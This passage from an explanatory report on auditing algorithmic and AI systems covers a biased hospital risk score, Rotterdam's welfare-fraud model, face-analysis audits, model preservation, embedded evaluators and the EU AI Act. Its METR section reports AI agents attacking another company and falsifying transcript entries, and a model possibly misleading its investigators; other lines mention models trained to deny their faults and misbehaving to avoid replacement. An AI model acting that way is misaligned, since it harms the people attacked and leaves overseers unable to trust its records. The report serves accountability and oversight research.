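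Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause by examining the score's inputs, outputs and training target, along with records of what later happened to the patients. They did not need the formula that training had produced. A full explanation of that formula would have shown how it predicted costs, which it did well.

### What changing the target achieved

The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, each with a different target. They tested the models on patients left out of the training and looked at who scored in the top 3%.

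| Training target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which may matter to a hospital that wants to save money.

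After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and training process but changing the target to a mixture of health and cost. In an experiment, this lowered the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, though this figure does not measure care in hospitals. The researchers hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

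New York's financial and health regulators acted on the study soon after it appeared. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they identified the product as Impact Pro and told its owner, UnitedHealth, either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

Obermeyer's group could not publish the patients' records, but it released synthetic data with similar statistical patterns, which other researchers have used to study the problem further. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reports a re-analysis in which using cost to measure illness misclassified patients at substantially different rates depending on whether they were enrolled in the programme. A single correction factor therefore probably wouldn't turn a cost score into a good measure of illness.

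*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that when developers have only cost data to train on, leaving out some of the inputs can make a risk score both more accurate about need and fairer. This can happen because an input that reflects how easily someone gets care will improve a prediction of cost but may make the score a worse measure of illness.

In November 2026, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used the synthetic data to look for errors that an average conceals. They converted the score into a prediction of chronic illness, grouped similar patients, and calculated for each group

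average error = average of (predicted illness − observed illness)

The score had no detectable overall error, but it underestimated illness in the sickest third of the records and overestimated it in the rest. To use invented numbers, an average error of −0.10 in one third and +0.05 in the other two thirds gives an overall average of zero. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, and within that third there was still a gap between Black and white patients. Correcting the score for very sick people in general would therefore fix only part of the problem. The method needs a model's predictions and the later outcomes, but not its internals.

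### Why doctors did not catch the errors

Doctors made the final decision about many of the patients, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made this share 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

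Doctors could see that an individual patient was ill, but not that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had a similar problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

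These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have caught 22 of them and missed 44, while raising about 159 false alarms. Staff would have noticed many false alarms, but someone had to collect the outcomes of all the stays to count the cases the model missed.

Both audits could have been done before the scores had been in use for years. Anyone with past insurance claims and health records could have compared the score's target, cost, with patients' illness before the score was sold. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a 2019 news report held by the AI Incident Database that developers should routinely run tests like Obermeyer's before deployment.

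### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank them by their risk of breaking the rules and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some only had to show documents, while others had investigators search their homes and count the toothbrushes. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, and Rotterdam took over its development in 2018.

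The model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees. Each tree asks up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person and ends in a number, and each new tree tries to correct the errors of the ones before it. The model combines the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read from the start, not opaque ones that someone explains afterwards.)

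Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain a welfare risk-scoring system, making more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries (*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code, and it handed over the model when they raised the prospect of going to court.

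The city refused to provide the training data and sent charts summarising it instead. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that they found the individual records, without names, in the code of the charts' web page. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, points out that most municipalities do not disclose this much, even by accident.

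### How the journalists tested it

Braun and colleagues first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. A difference between groups might come from something else, such as age, so they also made two copies of the records. They set everyone's gender to male in one copy and to female in the other, scored both, and counted how many people in each were above the threshold for the riskiest 10%.

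Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the threshold for a high score when everything else stayed the same. The average difference in scores was nearly 0.02 in this test but only 0.01 between the real men and women, so other characteristics of the real groups had hidden part of the effect. For parents, comparing the real groups overstated the effect. Real parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but giving everyone one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the parents' higher risk scores must have come from other things parents had in common.

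Changing all the inputs about Dutch language skills from good to poor made a person 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold. Language is a rough proxy for ethnicity, which the model did not receive directly. When the journalists combined several disadvantages, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold as a single Dutch man.

Some of these imaginary people may have been unlike anyone in Rotterdam, for example someone over 60 with a young child. The journalists reduced this problem by applying over 130 rules found in the code and data, including one that a parent must have at least one child. They also repeated the tests on synthetic records and got mostly similar results.

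### What access to the model added

The test with two copies is a black-box method by the usual distinction, although Lighthouse Reports describes the work as taking the model apart from the inside. Nobody has to read the decision trees, because the test requires only realistic records and permission to score them as often as necessary. The journalists had the model, so they could do this without the city's help for each test.

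The code and data were more useful for finding causes. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Lighthouse and WIRED, 2023; republished by the Pulitzer Center) describes a field for caseworkers' comments. The system converted any comment to 1 and a blank to 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect. In the field for the person's language, half the records contained a 0, and the city didn't know what the 0 meant.

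Age had the largest influence on the scores, and young people scored higher. Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27. A sample matching their share of the city's welfare recipients would have included about 880. The city's own ranking of the inputs showed how important age was, but finding out how little evidence there was about young people required the training data.

The training target was also poor, because the records showed whether an earlier investigation had found a breach of the rules but did not distinguish an honest mistake on a form from deliberate fraud. In a written answer to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the Dutch government repeated the city's explanation that the model did not detect fraud but estimated the chance that something was wrong with a benefit. This is a fair description of the target, but people whose homes were searched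 were treated more like suspects.

The city had also chosen people for earlier investigations in different ways, including at random and after anonymous tips. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules. If the city investigates 100 men at random, it finds 20 breaches. If it investigates 100 women after tips, and the tips are fairly good, it may find 40. A model trained on these cases will learn that women are twice as risky. (The numbers are invented, and Rotterdam did not reveal how it had selected each person.)

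The Rotterdam journalists had the complete model and could show whom it flagged. They never obtained the results of the investigations, so they couldn't tell whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often, or how often the model was wrong about each group. Obermeyer's group had data on patients' health and could show that the score misjudged their need for care.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found that the model was 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. Random checks had found breaches in about 21% of cases. If this means that investigations would find breaches 50% more often, the model would raise the rate to about 32%, and about two thirds of the people it picked would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the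 city's figure is right, but the gain is small for such an intrusive system.

### What Rotterdam had already done

The journalists published their findings in March 2023, about two years after Rotterdam stopped using the model. The city had changed the selection of inputs four times and removed some proxies for ethnicity, but told Braun and colleagues that it could not eliminate the bias. The city's code included a test for whether particular groups received too many high scores. The city said it had never run that test, though it had run similar ones and found groups that did.

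The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had reported on the risks before the journalists did, in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021, and the city accepted all its recommendations. The journalists let the public see how large the differences were, in a year when the city was designing a replacement. In 2021 a city councillor had still insisted that there was no bias in the model's input or output.

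van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have identified the biases before using the model by looking critically at its categories. They say the city discontinued it in 2023 after the investigation, but its use had already stopped in 2021. Their main argument seems right for language and gender, which were on the list of inputs. The list would not have revealed the shortage of young people in the data or the size of any effect.

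The audit office later examined Rotterdam's algorithms again and was considerably less critical, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. The city adopted rules for its algorithms in 2022, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposes revising those rules in response to the auditors' advice, the city's own experience and the EU's AI Act.

### Face analysis, before and after a public audit

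The third case offers a better measurement of what happens after an audit. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament, chosen so that women and people with darker skin were well represented. All three services made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

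The researchers had notified the companies in December 2017, before naming them in public. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
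|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

The three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, Amazon's error rate on these women was still 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, while neither company made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

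The comparison does not prove that being named caused the improvement, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Kairos is also an imperfect comparison because it had responded publicly to the first audit, even though that audit had not tested it. But the two unnamed companies' results in 2018 looked much like the named companies' results in 2017, which would be surprising if the whole industry had been improving quickly. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, so it very likely had some influence.

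Nobody outside the companies had examined the models' internals. IBM and Microsoft stressed the need for more varied training data but did not say exactly what they had changed. Because each company hosted its own service, it could replace the model for every customer.

An improvement on one test can be misleading. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit found 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence. A US government study in 2019 examined a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found that many systems produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. A developer could fix the fault found in the audit and leave a similar one in its other products.

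### Why a language model is harder to audit

These systems produced simple outputs that an auditor could count. The hospital software and Rotterdam's model each produced a score, and the face services chose between two labels. A chatbot's reply may be accurate, flattering and evasive in different places, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before measuring how often it occurs.

Rotterdam's 315 inputs were also few enough for the journalists to test every one. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar method on language models when they edited prompts to find the causes of odd replies, but there is no complete list of edits to try. A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a fixed scoring formula gives an auditor the same result as it gives a hospital. (Some simple systems fail even this condition. Another answer published by the Tweede Kamer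 (2021) concerns the Dutch town of Nissewaard, which gave up its welfare-fraud program after a review found that the same input produced different outputs.)

The hospital auditors' greatest advantage was that they knew the training target, and it was simple: next year's medical cost. A chatbot's training usually has several stages and several rewards, and their combined effect is harder to predict. But some of those rewards resemble the cost target, including the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI partly blamed for ChatGPT's flattery. Someone who knew about the ratings could have suspected the problem without seeing any weights, just as someone who knew about the cost target could have suspected that the score would underestimate the needs of people who get less care.

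This approach works less well when the target is reasonable but the network learned the wrong thing from it, as with the sensor network that gave a false alarm on weak readings. An auditor who knew everything about that network's training would still have had to test it on weak readings or examine its weights to find the fault.

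## What later study needs: preserved models, outside access and legal powers

An auditor can test a network on weak readings only while someone has a copy of it. The journalists in the Rotterdam case needed the city's model and OpenAI needed its stored training data, and in both cases the owner could have deleted them or refused access. Hosted models are most at risk of being lost to outside study, because outsiders cannot test one after the developer switches it off. Downloadable models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are safer because nobody can recall the copies.

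### Keeping the weights of retired models

On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex that Thursday. Codex was then a family of code-writing models, including code-davinci-002; OpenAI now sells a programming assistant under the same name. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and called this an undercount.

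OpenAI recommended that Codex users switch to GPT-3.5, but researchers can't check a published Codex result with a different model. Suppose a paper reports that Codex solved 60 of 100 programming tasks, and another team repeats the experiment with GPT-3.5 and gets 45. The team would need Codex itself to tell whether the paper was wrong or the two models simply differ.

After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to use Codex for a limited time, without saying how long. Most researchers had lost access, but the model was still running. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure in June, more than two months after the shutdown, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* still listed the model for existing customers of its cloud service.

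AI Snake Oil also noted that OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months. Anthropic, which had full access to the weights, published its studies of Claude's internals two to five months after releasing the models. Outsiders working at that pace could easily have lost access to the model before they finished.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid being replaced, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

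Anthropic still retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them publicly grow roughly in proportion to their number. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Storing weights is much cheaper than serving them to millions of people, and an investigator may need a model for only a few weeks. A developer could therefore store every model and load one when someone has a reason to study it.

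Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would lapse if the company failed. It also gives outsiders no right to use the stored models, though Anthropic said it was exploring ways to keep some of them public. The promise doesn't cover the kind of training records that showed why Claude replied in Russian and why ChatGPT mentioned goblins.

For each retired model, Anthropic will also store a report that includes an interview with the model about its development and use. The interviews are mainly meant to record any preferences the model expresses. They could give an investigator leads, but a model may be unable to describe its own faults, and the models in AuditBench had learned to deny theirs.

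Anthropic's promise went beyond anything then seen at other AI laboratories, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*.

### Transcripts without the model

An investigation in summer 2026 had the opposite problem, with plenty of records but no access to the main model. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

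METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its evidence in unusual detail. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, the investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

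The investigators got all of this in stages. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts that it had selected more broadly, some of which overlapped with the first set.

To check how complete the records were, the investigators randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity. They could make these estimates only because they had two separate records of the same events. The check was necessary because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the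 cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators handed most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

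The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, so that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it prevented the investigators from testing explanations in the most direct way, by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changed.

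Suppose a device running the sensor network from the first section logs two readings of 0.5 and an alarm. An engineer can tell from the log alone that the alarm was false, but not why. An engineer who also has the weights can find the cause by running the readings through the network again and recalculating *h₁* and *h₂*, so nobody needs to have stored the activations.

The same is broadly true of a language model. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted weights and the transcripts, someone could later run the transcripts through the model and study its activations at the relevant points. Deleting either would make that impossible.

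Shortly before this investigation began, METR had set out what such an investigation should have. According to The Decoder, it asked for the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper study, it wanted to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changed. At OpenAI, the investigators had interviews and most of the transcripts. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so they could describe the agents' stated reasons but not trace the behaviour to its source.

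OpenAI published its own report on the same day, which METR had not seen in advance and did not verify. According to Fortune (2026), the company responded partly by monitoring its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely. This may help catch a recurrence sooner, but it does not explain the original behaviour.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

METR entered OpenAI in July because the company invited it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made longer arrangements of this kind, after signing a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The outsiders, called embedded assessors or evaluators, work in the companies' offices and see unpublished information.

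Anthropic announced its arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff members have nearly the same access to tools and systems as the company's own risk-assessment team. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

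Three weeks later, similar removals affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could tell readers about the removals, but they have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

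Anthropic is also working with Accenture, the consulting firm that built the first version of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. A joint programme of this size will make Accenture's independence harder to demonstrate.

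In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms for all four. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

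| Assessor | What it may examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as the company's own risk team can | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can prove it independently |
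| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internals | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's assessors explicitly assigned to analyse a model's internals, and it reports mainly to OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The assessors whose reports are more independent will rely mainly on what models write and on the company's records. Apollo's access to checkpoints might allow some white-box work, but the published terms don't guarantee it. These arrangements therefore still do little for outsiders who want to publish an account of a commercial model's internals, although such a study might find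 a fault the developer has missed.

The assessors at OpenAI will also concentrate on models in training and internal use, which could reveal a fault before release, when it is easier to repair. Transluce's study may be the most relevant to people already using a model, since Transluce can publish only about released models. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

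OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers told NPR that the programme falls short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet. Anthropic had also said that standards were lacking two months earlier.

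Talking with staff matters because test results leave out some evidence. For example, an assessor who saw only OpenAI's measurements of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would probably have missed the testers' unease about it.

All these arrangements also depend on the company's continued goodwill, which can influence what an assessor writes. After the July incident, METR said it had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It acknowledged that this worry had affected its judgement while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

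### How the EU's AI Act treats systems already in use

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, creates some of these rights. It also makes allowances for systems already on the market when its rules began to apply.

The Act's requirements have applied to developers of new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. For models released earlier, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, Article 111 gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that withdraws one of these models before the deadline may never have to produce the documents the Act requires, which would leave later investigators with fewer records.

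High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. The rules for them were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, as long as it made no significant changes to its design.

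Systems intended for use by public authorities get more time rather than a permanent exemption, and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. A model like Rotterdam's would probably fall under this rule, so a city using one today could wait almost four years before complying. The Act's bans, such as the one on certain kinds of social scoring, apply to both old and new systems.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a serious risk on a European scale. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. That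 wording seems broad enough to cover weights and activations, though neither is mentioned.

The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strongest over hosted models, since a recall order would not reach downloaded copies. The powers may not cover research models, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The main model in the July incident could fall under that exemption.

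A right to evaluate a model is of little use once the developer has deleted it. The Act will require developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but it does not generally require them to keep the model itself. Six months is a short time, given that the audits in Rotterdam and at the American hospital appeared years after the events they examined.

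No provision requires anyone to understand how a model computes its answers. Article 13 comes closest by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A company can probably satisfy both by explaining what the system predicts, what information it uses and how staff act on the result, without knowing what happens inside the network.

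Developers of general-purpose models have to document the design and training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for. This could be useful, since knowing the training targets of the hospital score and ChatGPT was enough to give reason to suspect their faults. But developers only have to give the document to the Commission's AI Office on request, and they don't have to publish it.

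## Whether releasing first locks in opaque designs

The EU's AI Act lets companies keep using networks that nobody can explain. As products, chips and expertise build up around these networks, switching to ones that people can understand may become too expensive. Economists call this lock-in. It matters for retroactive study because a model designed for inspection would be much easier to investigate.

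### How an early lead can become permanent

The standard account of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes buyers who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* notes, for example, that a track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting railways use it.

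Suppose AI developers choose one at a time between an opaque design and a readable one, and that the next developer's payoff is

opaque design: 10 + *n*

readable design: 6 + 2*m*

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of developers who have already chosen each design. (All the figures are invented.) The first developer compares 10 with 6 and chooses the opaque design. The second compares 11 with 6 and does the same, and the gap keeps growing. Yet ten developers who all chose the readable design would have received 150 in total, compared with 145 for ten who chose the opaque one, and later developers would have gained even more. Everyone chose sensibly and the group still ended up with the worse design.

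At the start, a government could have made the two designs equally attractive by paying the first developer 4 and the second 2 to choose the readable one. Once ten developers have chosen the opaque design, the next one gets 20 from it and 6 from the readable design. The government would now have to pay seven developers in a row, starting at 14, for a total of 56. This is why Arthur thinks ordinary taxes and subsidies have trouble undoing lock-in.

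Chance can decide which technology gets ahead. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two kinds of buyer who arrive in random order and prefer different technologies. Suppose each buyer values their favourite 3 points more than the other technology, and each adoption adds 1 point to a technology's value. If one technology happens to get 4 adoptions ahead, even buyers who prefer the other will choose it, so its lead will keep growing.

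One of Arthur's examples is the car engine. Petrol gained its decisive advantage over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Arthur cites engineering studies suggesting that steam might have done as well with equal development. A later comparison would have compared a mature petrol engine with a neglected steam engine, so petrol would have seemed better from the start. Comparisons between opaque and readable AI models have the same weakness.

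David Collingridge described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best. Neural networks benefited from this when researchers began running them on graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games.

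### Doubts about lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that past choices often limit present ones without doing harm, and that other choices turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have known about a better option and obtained it at a price worth paying, but did not. They think this is rare because somebody could usually make money by correcting the mistake. In the example above, a company that owned the readable design could pay the first two developers to use it and recover the money from later ones.

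They support this with the history of video recorders. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the United States for nearly two years. VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977, could record for twice as long, and were outselling Betamax within months. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* lists VHS as an inferior technology that won through lock-in, but in this account the early leader lost to a product that buyers preferred.

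The reply is less convincing for AI. People who want longer tapes can pay for them, but much of the harm from an opaque system falls on people who did not choose it, such as the welfare recipients in Rotterdam. The seller of a readable system cannot charge those people for the protection it gives them. Opaque designs could therefore remain dominant without any lock-in, because the companies that choose them do not bear all of the harm.

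### Rudin's argument

Lock-in does harm only if there is a better design to change to. Cynthia Rudin argues that one already exists for many important decisions. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model.

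Rudin also disputes the belief that opaque models are more accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts about a person, a simple model often does just as well. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and past offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. She proposes that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well.

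The philosopher Alex John London objected in the same year that doctors have long prescribed effective drugs without knowing how they work, so careful testing can justify using a system that nobody understands. The hospital score in the previous sections partly supports both sides. Researchers found its fault without reading the formula, but only after years of use, and someone might have questioned the target sooner if anyone could have read the formula.

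A more serious difficulty is that Rudin's proposal works best with tables of facts. Unlike a rule about someone's age, a rule about the 400th word of a document usually makes no sense on its own. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which surveys newer designs and sorts them into five overlapping families, reports that readable models were until recently too limited for difficult language tasks.

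| Approach | What a person can read | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mathematical parts | How each input affects the result, for example as a curve | The model can express less and is slower to train |
| Named concepts | Which concepts led to the output | The training data may need labels, and the model may lose some ability |
| Separate parts for separate meanings | How much each meaning of a word contributes | Keeping the meanings apart without extensive labelling |
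| Modules chosen by a router | Which modules handled the input | Coordinating the modules |
| Few active connections or components | A small circuit for each task | Training is harder, and the model may lose some ability |

Developers already use the fourth approach in large models such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mainly because leaving most modules idle saves computing. So developers do replace established designs when a new one takes less computing to run. But knowing which module processed a question does not explain what the module did with it.

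### OpenAI's sparse models

In an ordinary, or "dense", network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after every training step and setting most to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept during the first half of training, and their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

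The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of a model that could do each one while everything else stayed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit alone does the task almost perfectly, and the model fails at it when the circuit is removed.

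A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, so the model closes only one. The researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the complete model did make it. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made it too, so studying the sparse model had also exposed a fault in them.

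These circuits are favourable examples because the researchers chose them for their apparent simplicity. Each took about a day to work out. In more complex tasks, many neurons still served several purposes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse models without choosing tasks first. They switched off one weight at a time, collected the passages where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule describing them. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then tested each rule on new text, switching the weight back on only where the rule applied:

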